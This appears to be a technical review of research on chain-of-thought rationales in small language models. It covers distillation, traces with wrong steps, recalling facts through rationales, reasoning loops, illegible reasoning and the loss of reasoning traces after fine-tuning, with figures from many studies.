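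Larger blocks also keep more calculations intact. "3 × 2 = 6" counts as five words when a program splits the text at spaces, so it never fits in a three-word block. Several pairings, especially those with Gemma 4, needed five-word blocks to recover half the gap on mathematics problems. Wang and Wei suggest that these problems require combinations of quantities and operators.

Model size probably explains some of the difference, since the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models Liu tested usually rejected an added wrong number. But size can't be the only factor. When Liu put an intermediate result from the same rationale at the end, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave it as the answer 86% of the time and Llama-3.2-1B only 25%. Sentence shuffling often leaves an intermediate result at the end, so it should mislead the Qwen model more than the Llama model.

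Sentence order can also matter in tasks other than arithmetic. Liu's small models did much worse at tracking swapped objects when the steps were shuffled. "Alice now has the ball" may be true after the second swap and false after the third, so the sentence's meaning depends on its position. A fact about a disease or a chemical reaction means the same thing anywhere in the text, which may be why shuffling sentences hurt performance so little on Wang and Wei's academic questions.

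### Training with the rationale after the answer

With distillation, a student model might learn from its teacher's rationales during training and then not need to write any when it answers. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested this on models that are now several generations old. The students were GPT-2 (probably the 1.5-billion-parameter version), Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) and Gemma-2B (about 2 billion). The teacher, Mistral-7B, wrote a rationale for each question after seeing the right answer.

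Some students learned to write the rationale before the answer label (such as "B"), and others learned to write it after. In the table, "key words" are the few words from the rationale that most influenced the label, according to a calculation on a trained GPT-2.

| Training text | GPT-2, % correct on CommonsenseQA | Phi-1.5, % correct | Gemma-2B, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 63.1 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
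| Rationale, then label | 67.2 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Shuffled rationale, then label | 34.6 | 19.4 | 25.8 |
| Label, then rationale | 70.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Label, then shuffled rationale | 69.6 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| Label, then key words only | 71.3 | 74.8 | 73.9 |

Putting the label first improved scores for all three students on all three question sets, by between 0.6 and 9 points. It also made word order in the rationale almost irrelevant, since shuffling the words lowered scores by at most 3 points.

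When the label comes first, the model chooses it with only the question in its input, and generation can stop before the rationale is written. Any improvement over training on labels alone must therefore come from how training with rationales changed the model's parameters. The four accounts in the first section can't explain this gain because they all concern text that comes before the answer. In the conditioning formula, r is empty, and training has improved the model's direct answer to x.

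This also explains why shuffling was so damaging when the rationale came first. The student had to produce jumbled text before answering, and its answer depended on that text. With the label first, the jumbled words affected only training. Masking words had a similar effect. When Wadhwa and colleagues masked 60% of the rationale, students that wrote the rationale first did worse than students trained on labels alone, while students that wrote the label first still benefited. Heavy masking often made the rationale-first students write mask symbols until they reached the length limit.

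Two other tests suggest that the content of the rationale matters during training. Putting a fixed number of meaningless tokens before the label helped GPT-2 somewhat, up to about 11 tokens, but never as much as a rationale. The key words worked as well as full rationales, but words chosen with Word2Vec, a method based on word similarity, gave almost no improvement over labels alone. The students seem to have learned which ideas connect a question to its answer, and a few well-chosen words are enough to teach them that.

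However, comparing the two orders is not a clean test of reasoning before answering. The teacher already had the answer when it wrote the rationales, and the paper's example opens with "The answer is B because". A student trained on such text states its answer at the start of the rationale even when the label comes last, so little reasoning can come before the answer.

The questions were also about common sense, which such models can often answer without any working. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, covered a wider range of tasks with LLaMA-2-7B, always placing the rationale before the answer. Compared with training on answers alone, rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of 18 tasks, but raised it by more than 40 points on all four sets of mathematics problems. Tasks for which the untrained model wrote longer rationales tended to gain more. By Zhu and colleagues'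 fitted line,

change in accuracy = 0.0029 × average rationale length − 0.5567

the gain disappears at a length of about 192 (0.5567/0.0029). Placing the rationale after the answer could still improve training in mathematics, but it would leave the student to get from the question to 624 in one pass. Wei and colleagues' early test on LaMDA, in which a rationale after the answer did not help, fits this expectation, although it involved prompting and no training.

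### Wrong traces with right answers

If rationales help by improving the training signal, it matters whether their steps need to be correct. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B on questions about a supplied text. Each training trace classified the question and then quoted the facts needed to answer it, and a program could check both parts. Both parts were correct in one version of the traces and deliberately wrong in the other, but the final answer was right in both versions.

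The question sets were CoTemp QA (events that overlap in time), MARCO (real search queries), and bAbI (simple reading exercises).

| Training text before the answer | CoTemp: Qwen / Llama, % correct | MARCO: Qwen / Llama, % correct | bAbI: Qwen / Llama, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 / 44.7 | 3.4 / 33.4 | 97.9 / 96.5 |
| Correct trace | 52.9 / 39.6 | 26.3 / 33.7 | 94.4 / 94.4 |
| Incorrect trace | 63.9 / 45.6 | 20.3 / 28.9 | 95.2 / 86.2 |

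Models trained on correct traces did better than those trained on incorrect ones in three of the six comparisons and worse in the other three. One CoTemp question was where a man had worked while he was also employed by a university in 1965 and 1966. The Llama model trained on incorrect traces produced a trace about a job at a Royal Air Force college in 1959, but still gave the correct answer, "History Museum of Armenia". Bhambri and colleagues suggest that student models learn the layout of the trace and ignore its meaning.

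But most of these tasks didn't need a trace. The answer was in the supplied text, so a student could find it there and ignore a wrong trace. Students trained without any trace did about as well as the others, or better, in five of the six cases. The exception was Qwen on MARCO, where correct and wrong traces both helped a lot, and correct ones helped by 6 points more.

The incorrect traces may also have been less incorrect than intended. By the paper's measure, the Llama model trained on them quoted the right facts for 73.6% of the CoTemp questions. On MARCO, both students quoted the right passage more often after training on incorrect traces than on correct ones. If those scores are accurate, many of the supposedly incorrect traces gave the student useful text to condition on.

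Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether correct traces and correct answers occurred together in the students trained on incorrect traces. They found no significant association for either model and took this as confirmation that the two are independent, but failing to detect an association doesn't show that there is none. They found some sign that trace correctness matters more in a larger student. Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.0% on CoTemp with correct traces and 79.3% with incorrect ones, though it scored slightly higher, 82.9%, with no traces.

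Traces that help a student model need not be easy to read. Most of the models tested were more accurate on CoTemp with long traces from DeepSeek-R1 than with the short, program-checked ones, but people found the long traces harder to follow. A separate group of 25 people rated each type of trace on a five-point scale for how well it explained the model's conclusion. R1's traces averaged 3.31 and the checked ones averaged 4.86.

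### Choosing rationales that suit the student

Other results suggest that the quality of rationales does matter. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, had GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, write several rationales for each question. They then chose a few of them for training Flan-T5 students of 60 million to 3 billion parameters. Filters removed many of the rationales that led to a wrong answer, as well as near-duplicates. From the rest, they kept the three per question with the lowest "rationale difficulty":

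RD(r) = PPL(a|x,r) / PPL(a|x)

Here *a* is the right answer and PPL is perplexity, a measure of how improbable the answer is under the student model. For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the token's probability. If the right answer has a probability of 0.05 given the question alone and 0.5 with the rationale added, perplexity falls from 20 to 2, so RD = 2/20 = 0.1. A low value means the rationale makes the right answer much more probable for that student.

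Yan and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.6% over the baseline, using fewer rationales. Compared with training on all the rationales, selection raised GSM8K scores from 2.6% to 7.0% for the 60-million-parameter student and from 7.6% to 10.2% for the 3-billion-parameter one. The largest gain was at tracking shuffled objects, where the 3-billion-parameter student rose from 43.1% to 100%. That gain is partly due to an oddly low baseline, since a student a quarter of that size scored 89.3% without selection.

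It is harder to tell how much each filter contributes. Without the correctness filter, the smallest student's score fell from 11.3% to 5.7% on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, but rose from 82.2% to 89.3% on object tracking. Removing any one filter also gave a lower SVAMP score than the 10.7% the student reached with no filtering. It would be strange for two filters to work worse than none, so some of these differences may be noise.

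A low RD also doesn't guarantee valid steps, because RD measures the readout. A rationale that states the right answer after a bad derivation can have a very low RD. Yan and colleagues kept some rationales that had led the teacher to a wrong answer, provided they made the right answer more probable for the student. With the 250-million-parameter student, this worked slightly better than using only correct rationales, for example 65.7% instead of 64.9% on StrategyQA. Training on the teacher's own answers, including the wrong ones, reduced the StrategyQA score to 61.7%.

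This study and the one by Bhambri and colleagues therefore both suggest that a small student can tolerate some faulty steps as long as the final answer in its training data is right. Their results on whether better rationales help differ less than they seem to, because "better" means more useful to the student in one study and factually correct in the other. Neither study shows that wrong steps are harmless when the student needs correct ones to reach the answer, as in the longer iGSM problems, where another problem's trace did not help. A direct test would be to change one intermediate result in each of the rationales with the lowest RD, keep the right final answer, and train the same student separately on the original and changed versions.

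## Can a model ground itself in facts that it recalls?

A question such as "Who was the 10th King of Nepal?" needs no derivation. The name is either in the model's parameters or it isn't. Yet *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name when it answered immediately and the right one, Birendra, when it wrote a rationale first.

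Self-grounding could explain this. The model may write down related facts that it recalls easily, and those facts may make the right answer more probable. Extra processing could also explain it, since writing the rationale gives the model more forward passes before it answers.

### Writing facts before answering

The idea of having a model state facts before it answers is older than reasoning models. In *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write 20 short statements for each question. For "penguins have [blank] wings", a useful statement would be that birds have two wings and a penguin is a bird. A second model, T5 (11 billion parameters), answered the question once with each statement and once without any, and the method kept the answer with the highest probability. On NumerSense, a set of sentences with a missing number, accuracy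 rose from 67.5% to 78.0%. Unrelated sentences from GPT-3 raised it only to 68.5%.

The gain depended heavily on the size of the model that wrote the facts. Statements from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 added 10.5 points and those from the 6.7-billion version added 5, while those from the 1.3- and 0.4-billion versions gave no significant improvement. Smaller models gained more from reading the facts. With GPT-3's statements, the smallest T5 did as well as the 3-billion-parameter T5 did without them. Small models could make good use of facts that they could not write themselves, which is a problem for self-grounding because one model has to do both.

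*Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used the same model to recite a passage from memory and then answer the question. In the paper's example, few texts state that the tenth decimal of π is 5, but many contain 3.1415926535, so a model can write out the digits and read off the answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, recitation raised the score of the 20-billion-parameter UL2 from 10.2% to 14.2%, the 30-billion OPT from 15.0% to 17.8% and the 62-billion PaLM from 25.8% to 28.7%.

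Some of that gain may come from voting, because the recitation scores used a majority vote over 20 attempts and the direct answers did not. On HotpotQA, where each question combines several facts, ordinary rationales were also scored by a vote over 20 attempts, and recitation beat them by only 0.9 to 2.7 points. None of these three models is small.

### Filler and recalled facts

Gekhman and colleagues used models whose thinking mode can be turned on or off, so that both conditions draw on the same stored facts. They asked the models 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, 90% of which need only one fact, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

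The main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. It can be high even when the model is usually wrong. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being right, pass@1 is 2% but pass@100 is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both question sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Questions that needed reasoning or several steps did not clearly benefit more than the others, although there were few such questions.

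To find out why thinking helped, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's rationales with other text and had it answer again.

| Text before the answer | Compared with | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| "Let me think.", written once | An immediate answer | Whether thinking mode helps by itself |
| "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the real rationale | The same sentence written once | Extra processing |
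| Facts from the rationale, without the answer | Filler of the same length | Content |
| The real rationale | Repeated filler | Everything that filler can't supply |

Compared with an immediate answer, repeated filler raised single-attempt accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. It also consistently beat the single sentence, so the gain did not come only from being in thinking mode. The older models in earlier sections did not benefit from dots without special training, but training to write long rationales may have enabled Gemini to use the extra passes. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew with filler length up to 2,048 tokens, then shrank.

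Filler never matched real rationales on pass@k, but the gap looks small for single attempts. With real rationales, Gekhman and colleagues report single-attempt accuracy of 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, using slightly reduced versions of both sets. If those figures are comparable, filler accounted for about three-quarters of the gain from real rationales on SimpleQA-Verified and more than four-fifths on EntityQuestions.

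The paper's summary measure makes filler's shortfall look more important than it may be for someone who asks only once. It averages the relative gain from thinking over k = 1 to 100, with weights proportional to k:

Ω = Σ_k k · (pass@k with thinking − pass@k without) / (pass@k without) ÷ Σ_k k

About half of Ω's weight is on values of k above 70, and only 1/5,050 is on a single attempt. Ω therefore mostly measures whether the model can ever reach the right answer, which may depend more on the content of a rationale than a typical first answer does.

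Gekhman and colleagues found evidence that the content of a rationale matters. They used another model to list the facts in each rationale, then removed any that only repeated the question or that linked it to the right answer or to the answer Gemini had given. With thinking off and the remaining facts in the prompt, Gemini recovered most of the gain in pass@k and did much better than with filler of the same length. With thinking on and the list in place of the rationale, it did as well on EntityQuestions as with the full rationale, while using far fewer tokens.

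The right answer could still appear in the list in another context, so in a stricter version, the researchers removed every fact that mentioned it. Scores fell but stayed well above those with filler, so copying can't account for the whole effect.

In the Nepal example, Gemini also got the answer right with thinking off when its prompt listed the earlier kings. When the list was replaced with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. The tenth name continues a familiar list, so this is closer to reciting the digits of π than to being reminded of something by a related topic.

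Another example fits the extra-processing explanation better. Asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini wrote a rationale that only restated the question and planned a web search, then correctly answered 2018. It also answered 2018 after repeated filler, but got the year wrong after a single "Let me think."

The facts seem to help only when they are closely connected to the question. In the previous section, Wikipedia passages on the right topic gave almost no gain. The fact-list experiment tests only the readout, because Gemini had already written the facts with thinking on and may have needed the extra passes to recall them.

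### When a recalled fact is false

When a model conditions on facts it has generated, some of those facts can be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues collected 100 rationales for each question and checked every fact separately, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search. They left out rationales with no facts or with facts that the checker could not verify. A manual check of 20 verdicts found no errors.

| Question set | Right answers when all facts were correct, % | Right answers when at least one fact was false, % |
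|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4 | 26.4 |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1 | 32.2 |

These gaps exaggerate the harm that false facts do, because a hard question makes both false facts and wrong answers more likely. Suppose a model writes 100 rationales for an easy question and 100 for a hard one, and that 90 of the easy question's rationales but only 10 of the hard question's are free of false facts. Suppose also that it gets the easy question right 80% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time, whether or not the rationale contains a false fact. Then 72 + 1 = 73 of the 100 rationales without false facts lead to a right answer, compared with 8 + 9 = 17 of the 100 with false facts. The gap is 56 percentage points even though false facts have no effect.

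To remove this distortion, Gekhman and colleagues compared rationales with and without a false fact within each question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They plotted accuracy with a false fact against accuracy without one. If false facts made no difference, the points would lie along a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If the lines pass close to the origin, accuracy on a question would fall from 50% with correct facts to 42% or 43% with a false one. Based on the pooled figures, it would have fallen to 32% or 23%.

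Even the smaller effect is uncertain. Some groups have as few as ten rationales, so their measured accuracies are noisy, and noise in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line. This alone could produce a slope somewhat below 1. A rationale that starts badly might also lead to both a false fact and a wrong answer, without the false fact causing the wrong answer. A more direct test would be to replace one true fact with a false one and ask the model for the answer again.

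Keeping only rationales that stated facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and also requiring all those facts to be correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, the same two steps raised accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% and then 59.8%. Checking facts this way is not very practical for answering individual questions, because anyone who can look up every fact in a rationale could look up the answer instead. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) suggests using the same check during training, to reward models for rationales with correct facts.

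### Do small models have enough facts to recall?

The results from *Thinking to Recall* may not carry over to small models. Qwen3-32B is more than three times as large as the largest models considered small here, and Google has not published the sizes of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The filler and fact-list experiments used only Flash. More direct tests suggest that small models would not gain more from thinking than these models did, even though Qwen3-32B, the weakest of the three at recall, had the largest relative gain.

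*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separated facts a model has stored from facts it can recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it, without writing a rationale. A fact counted as recalled only if the model could usually answer four questions about it without the passage. Two of these questions reversed the fact, such as by asking which band a bassist formed instead of who the band's bassist was.

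The table shows results for Google's Gemma 3 models, two of which are small. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of stored facts that the model could recall only with a rationale.

| Model | Stored, % of facts | Recalled directly, % | Stored and recalled only with a rationale, % | Stored but not recalled either way, % | Recovered by a rationale, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
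| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 21 |

The smaller models stored fewer facts and recovered a smaller share of those they had stored. The 1-billion-parameter model's 0.5% is only about ten facts, too few to estimate its recovery rate precisely. The requirement to answer all four questions is also strict, and the model may have known many of the other facts in only one direction.

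Even the gains in the table may not reflect better recall. In the three larger Gemma models, a rationale made it more likely that at least one of eight attempts was right, but less likely that nearly all were. This would happen if rationales made the guesses more varied. Models trained to think, such as GPT-5, improved on both measures and recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that rationales may help recall only after such training, which the Gemma models had not had, but acknowledge that the model families also differ in other ways.

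Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested smaller models that did have this kind of training. They compared ordinary thinking with an empty thinking section on the TriviaQA and Natural Questions datasets.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | TriviaQA without thinking, % | TriviaQA with thinking, % | Natural Questions without thinking, % | Natural Questions with thinking, % |
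|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 7 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 23.1 | 28.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | 45.2 | 60.1 | 24.6 | 30.7 |

The 7-billion-parameter model gained almost as much as the 20-billion one, but the 1.5-billion model barely improved, so training a model to think is not always enough. A lack of stored facts would explain the smallest model's result, but Ma and Hewitt did not measure how many facts each model had stored, and the three models differ in training as well as size.

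R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B may also have written out steps in its answers when its thinking section was empty. It probably did so on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, since it solved 65.5% of them without thinking and 64.9% with it. If it did the same for trivia, the table understates how much its rationales help.

The kind of rationale also matters. *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary rationales with recitation, in which the model states relevant information before it answers. Qwen2.5-7B, which had no special training to think, scored 51.6% on TriviaQA when it answered directly, 51.2% with an ordinary rationale and 57.4% with recitation. On Natural Questions, its scores were 28.7%, 28.3% and 34.8%. Qwen3-8B, which is trained to think, rose from 50.9% to 60.1% on TriviaQA with its own thinking, slightly above the 58.5% it reached with recitation.

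This is the best evidence here that a small model can ground itself in facts it recalls, but it doesn't test recall alone. Each prompt also contained up to ten related facts from an outside collection, and the researchers had removed only the facts that contained the answer. The models may have needed these facts to recite anything useful.

Ying and colleagues also trained models to write missing facts, which a copy of the same model without this training then used to answer. On questions that combine several facts, this helped models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in nearly all settings, but it did not help Qwen3-0.6B. When the prompt contained no outside facts, the training still raised accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B from 24.2% to 30.0%.

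The minimum size at which recalling facts helps a model seems to be between about 1 and 7 billion parameters. GPT-3 could write useful facts at 6.7 billion parameters but not at 1.3 billion, and thinking helped a 7-billion-parameter model recall trivia but hardly helped a 1.5-billion one. The threshold probably varies by model and subject, since a small model trained mainly on medical texts may be able to recall many medical facts but few historical ones.

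### Recall without a rationale

Models can also learn to recall more of their stored facts without writing anything first. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for immediate correct answers. They removed every test question about a fact covered in the training questions, so the models could not improve by memorising those facts.

On Natural Questions, training raised the scores of Qwen2.5-7B from 21.4% to 34.1%, Llama-3.1-8B from 30.2% to 46.4%, and OLMo-2-7B from 22.8% to 36.9%. Asking the untrained models for a rationale helped less, and not consistently. Given 256 attempts, the untrained models could usually reach the same facts, so training seems mainly to have raised the probability of answers the models could already give.

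Yang and colleagues also sampled 128 answers per question before training. Among the questions the model had first got wrong, training fixed about 52% of the errors when the right answer appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, but only 6% to 13% when it never appeared.

These results suggest that models can reach stored facts through rationales but don't need them to do so. Ma and Hewitt saw something similar when they rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers to trivia questions but let it keep its rationale. Its TriviaQA score rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, while its average rationale grew only from 94 to 107 tokens. On many of the questions it newly got right, it named the answer earlier and did not write a more careful chain of related facts.

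Training for better access has limits when the model rarely produces the right answer before training. On SimpleQA, the three models tested by Yang and colleagues started at 3.6% to 5.4%. The same training raised one model's score by less than a point and slightly lowered the other two.

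## When a small model is wrong, does its rationale look wrong?

If a small model answers by conditioning on words and facts it has just written, its answer should be only as good as that text. When the model can't produce anything useful, the text should be nonsense and the answer should be a guess. A reader who doesn't know the answer could then tell from the rationale when to distrust the model.

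This reasoning holds only if wrong answers come with bad text, so that the reader catches most errors, and right answers come with good text, so that the reader doesn't reject them. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and its text is visibly broken for 10 of the 30 wrong answers and 1 of the 70 right ones. Broken text is then a strong warning, because 10 of the 11 answers with it are wrong. But normal-looking text is only mildly reassuring, since 20 of the other 89 answers (22%) are wrong too, compared with 30% overall.

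### Six kinds of failure

The table sorts bad rationales by what is wrong with them. The example of a loop comes from *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the wrong step from *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025), and the false fact from *From Small to Large* (2026), which compares models on medical questions. The other examples are invented.

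| Failure | Example | Visible without knowing the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | A model repeats "the word is the two letters in order" until it runs out of room | Yes, even to a simple program |
| Missing, cut-off or illegible text | There is nothing between the markers that open and close the reasoning | Yes; a program can catch missing text, but illegible text needs a reader |
| Text about another problem | Asked about pages of letters, the model works out the price of a train ticket | Yes, if the reader compares it with the question |
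| A wrong step | "One-third of 9 = 4", so 5 of 9 butterflies remain | Only if the reader redoes the step |
| A false fact | A confident explanation rests on one wrong claim about anatomy | Only if the reader knows the fact or looks it up |
| A misread question | In the letter problem, the model overlooks "twice": 3 × 2 = 6 pages a week, 6 × 52 = 312 | Only if the reader rereads the question closely, since every step follows |

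The last three are fluent errors, and some are much harder to spot than the butterfly error. In another of Samineni and colleagues' examples, 40% of 200 students like basketball, 30% like chess and 20% like both. When asked how many like either, the model adds 80 and 60 to get 140. The arithmetic is right, but the reader has to notice that the sum counts 40 students twice.

There is little evidence on how often small models write about a different problem. For *Omni-MATH* (2024), a set of olympiad problems, GPT-4o classified the faulty steps in models' solutions, and one of its categories was steps unrelated to the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-72B was more prone to unrelated content than the other models, but it is far from small, and most faulty steps from the best models were logical errors. Unrelated text can also accompany a correct answer, as when the Llama student wrote about a job at a Royal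 Air Force college but still named the right museum.

### Loops

Pipis and colleagues tested reasoning models on AIME problems and counted a response as looping if it contained the same run of 30 tokens at least 20 times. They set the temperature to 0, so the software always picked the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it picks less probable tokens more often.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division, square roots and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They sampled with some randomness.

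| Model | Parameters (billions) | Looping on AIME at temperature 0, % (Pipis and colleagues) | Looping on LoopBench, % (Duan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 | 76 | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | 49 | 62.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 | – | 56.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 | 37 | 50.0 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 1.5 | 30 | – |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 7 | 10 | – |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 32 | 4 | 30.1 |
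| Qwen3-8B | 8 | – | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | – | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | – | 30.7 |

Pipis and colleagues conclude that smaller models loop more, while Duan and colleagues found no significant link with size. Their results conflict less than their conclusions. In the R1-Distill-Qwen family, larger models loop less on both tests. In the Qwen3 family, going from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters also reduces loops of repeated sentences on LoopBench, from 10.4% to 4.3%, but loops of repeated digits rise from 18.9% to 26.4% and cancel out the improvement. Size clearly isn't the only factor, since another distilled 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, looped on only 15.4% of LoopBench.

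Why would a model that is stuck repeat itself? Pipis and colleagues offer a simple model of it. Suppose that at some point in the training solutions, the next step makes progress with probability 1 − p and restates something already known with probability p. Restating is easy to learn. The right way forward depends on the problem, and a weak model may be unable to tell it apart from n − 1 other plausible steps. The best it can do is to spread the probability evenly, so that each of the n steps gets

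(1 − p) / n

while restating keeps p. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each step forward gets 0.7/5 = 0.14. At temperature 0, the software therefore picks the restatement, which leaves the model where it was, and the same thing happens again. Each repetition also makes the next one more probable.

If this is right, loops are a sign of difficulty, and the AIME results mostly support that. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its attempts at the problems it found hardest and in 13% of its attempts at the easiest. Pipis and colleagues also cut off one of its rationales just before the final loop and had both OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher model continue from there. The student looped in all five attempts and the teacher in none. When they sampled 50 continuations from each model with some randomness, 34 of the teacher's contained an insight that would advance the solution, compared with one of the student's.

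A loop can also follow a right answer. The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. It often gave the right answer and then got stuck repeating sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text." Discarding every looping response from this model would therefore discard many right answers.

A model that gets stuck in a loop may still be able to answer the question. In *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026), Liquid AI located the token that began each loop and trained the model to prefer other tokens at that point. Looping on difficult prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of a 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B at temperature 0. Test scores rose in both models. The training taught them no new mathematics or programming, so Liquid AI concludes that looping had kept them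 from giving answers they could already produce.

Loops are becoming less common, which limits what they can reveal about errors. Raising the sampling temperature removes most of them, and many developers recommend doing so. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* reports that the loop rate of a 1.2-billion-parameter model fell from 15.74% midway through training to 0.36% at the end. A model that no longer loops still makes mistakes, and more of them will be fluent.

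### Illegible text

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jozdien, 2025) is the best-known work on illegible rationales, but it is relevant here mainly because of what went wrong with it. Jozdien asked DeepSeek-R1 100 graduate-level science questions, three times each, without the answer options. GPT-4o then scored how hard the reasoning was to read, and much of it was gibberish.

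The blogger nostalgebraist then ran the same code with a different company hosting the model, and reports the results in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*. The share of outputs with an illegibility score of 7 or more fell from 20.3% to zero, and the share of wrong answers fell from 40.3% to 28.8%. Jozdien accepts that a faulty set-up had contaminated the original results. DeepSeek-R1 is also a very large model, so neither experiment measures how often small models become illegible.

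The faulty outputs still provide a rough test of whether illegible text comes with wrong answers. Of the 60 most illegible outputs, 42 led to a wrong answer, compared with about a third of the others, based on the overall figures. Illegibility was a useful warning, but it would have caught only about 35% of the errors, and 18 of the 60 flagged answers were right or partly right.

Some of that association comes from the difficulty of the questions. On questions where the three original outputs averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of the answers were wrong. With the new host, the text was readable, but 48% of the answers to the same questions were still wrong, so these questions were harder than most. To separate legibility from difficulty, Jozdien had also collected 100 outputs for each of 100 questions and compared outputs within each question. More legible reasoning went with better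 answers on some questions and worse answers on others. Overall, there was very little correlation.

When a model that normally writes clearly produces gibberish, the cause may therefore be the software running it more than the question. The gibberish is still a useful warning, because a faulty installation also gives worse answers when its text looks normal.

### Rationales that disappear after fine-tuning

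Organisations that adapt a small reasoning model to their own work usually fine-tune it on questions and answers without reasoning traces. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) studied how this affects four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on chemistry questions with explained answers, and regularly checked whether its responses contained an intact trace, meaning one that was complete and separate from the answer, but not necessarily correct.

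In Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the share of intact traces on chemistry questions fell to 0%, while accuracy kept rising to between 50% and 57%. A reader who treated the lack of an intact trace as a warning would have rejected every answer, including the correct ones.

The damage also spread to mathematics, and there a missing trace was far more informative. After training in its default format, Qwen3-8B wrote an intact trace for 60% of GSM8K problems. It got 80% of all the problems right, and 98% of those with an intact trace. These averages imply that it was right on only about 53% of the rest:

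(0.80 − 0.60 × 0.98) / 0.40 ≈ 0.53

They also imply that more than nine in ten of its wrong answers came without an intact trace. This is the strongest support for the idea that wrong answers come with bad text, but it comes from a model that fine-tuning had damaged. About a quarter of the right answers also had no intact trace, so the result doesn't show that right answers come with good text.

Small choices in the training format had large effects on whether models kept their reasoning traces intact. When training examples contain no reasoning, developers can include an empty pair of reasoning markers or leave the markers out. The distilled Llama-R1-8B kept intact traces for all GSM8K problems when trained with empty markers, but for only 58% when trained without them. Qwen3-8B did better without markers. Twist and colleagues could often limit the damage by including the empty markers but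 not training the model to predict them. Olmo-3-7B, whose traces mostly broke off partway, was harder to repair. Even after training on complete traces written by GPT-5-mini, it produced intact traces for only 22% of GSM8K problems.

### Wrong answers often read well

In mathematics, a wrong answer nearly always comes with an error in the rationale. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level training looked for the earliest error in solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with a wrong final answer, they failed to find an error in fewer than 1%.

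But those experts had a reference solution to consult while they looked for errors, which Zheng and colleagues supplied because annotators had hesitated without it. Even with that help, the first three experts agreed on where the error was in only 67% of the faulty solutions to GSM8K problems and 48% of those to Omni-MATH problems. For solutions without errors, they agreed on 96% and 80%. Zheng and colleagues also discarded about 30% of all solutions, mostly because the experts could not agree.

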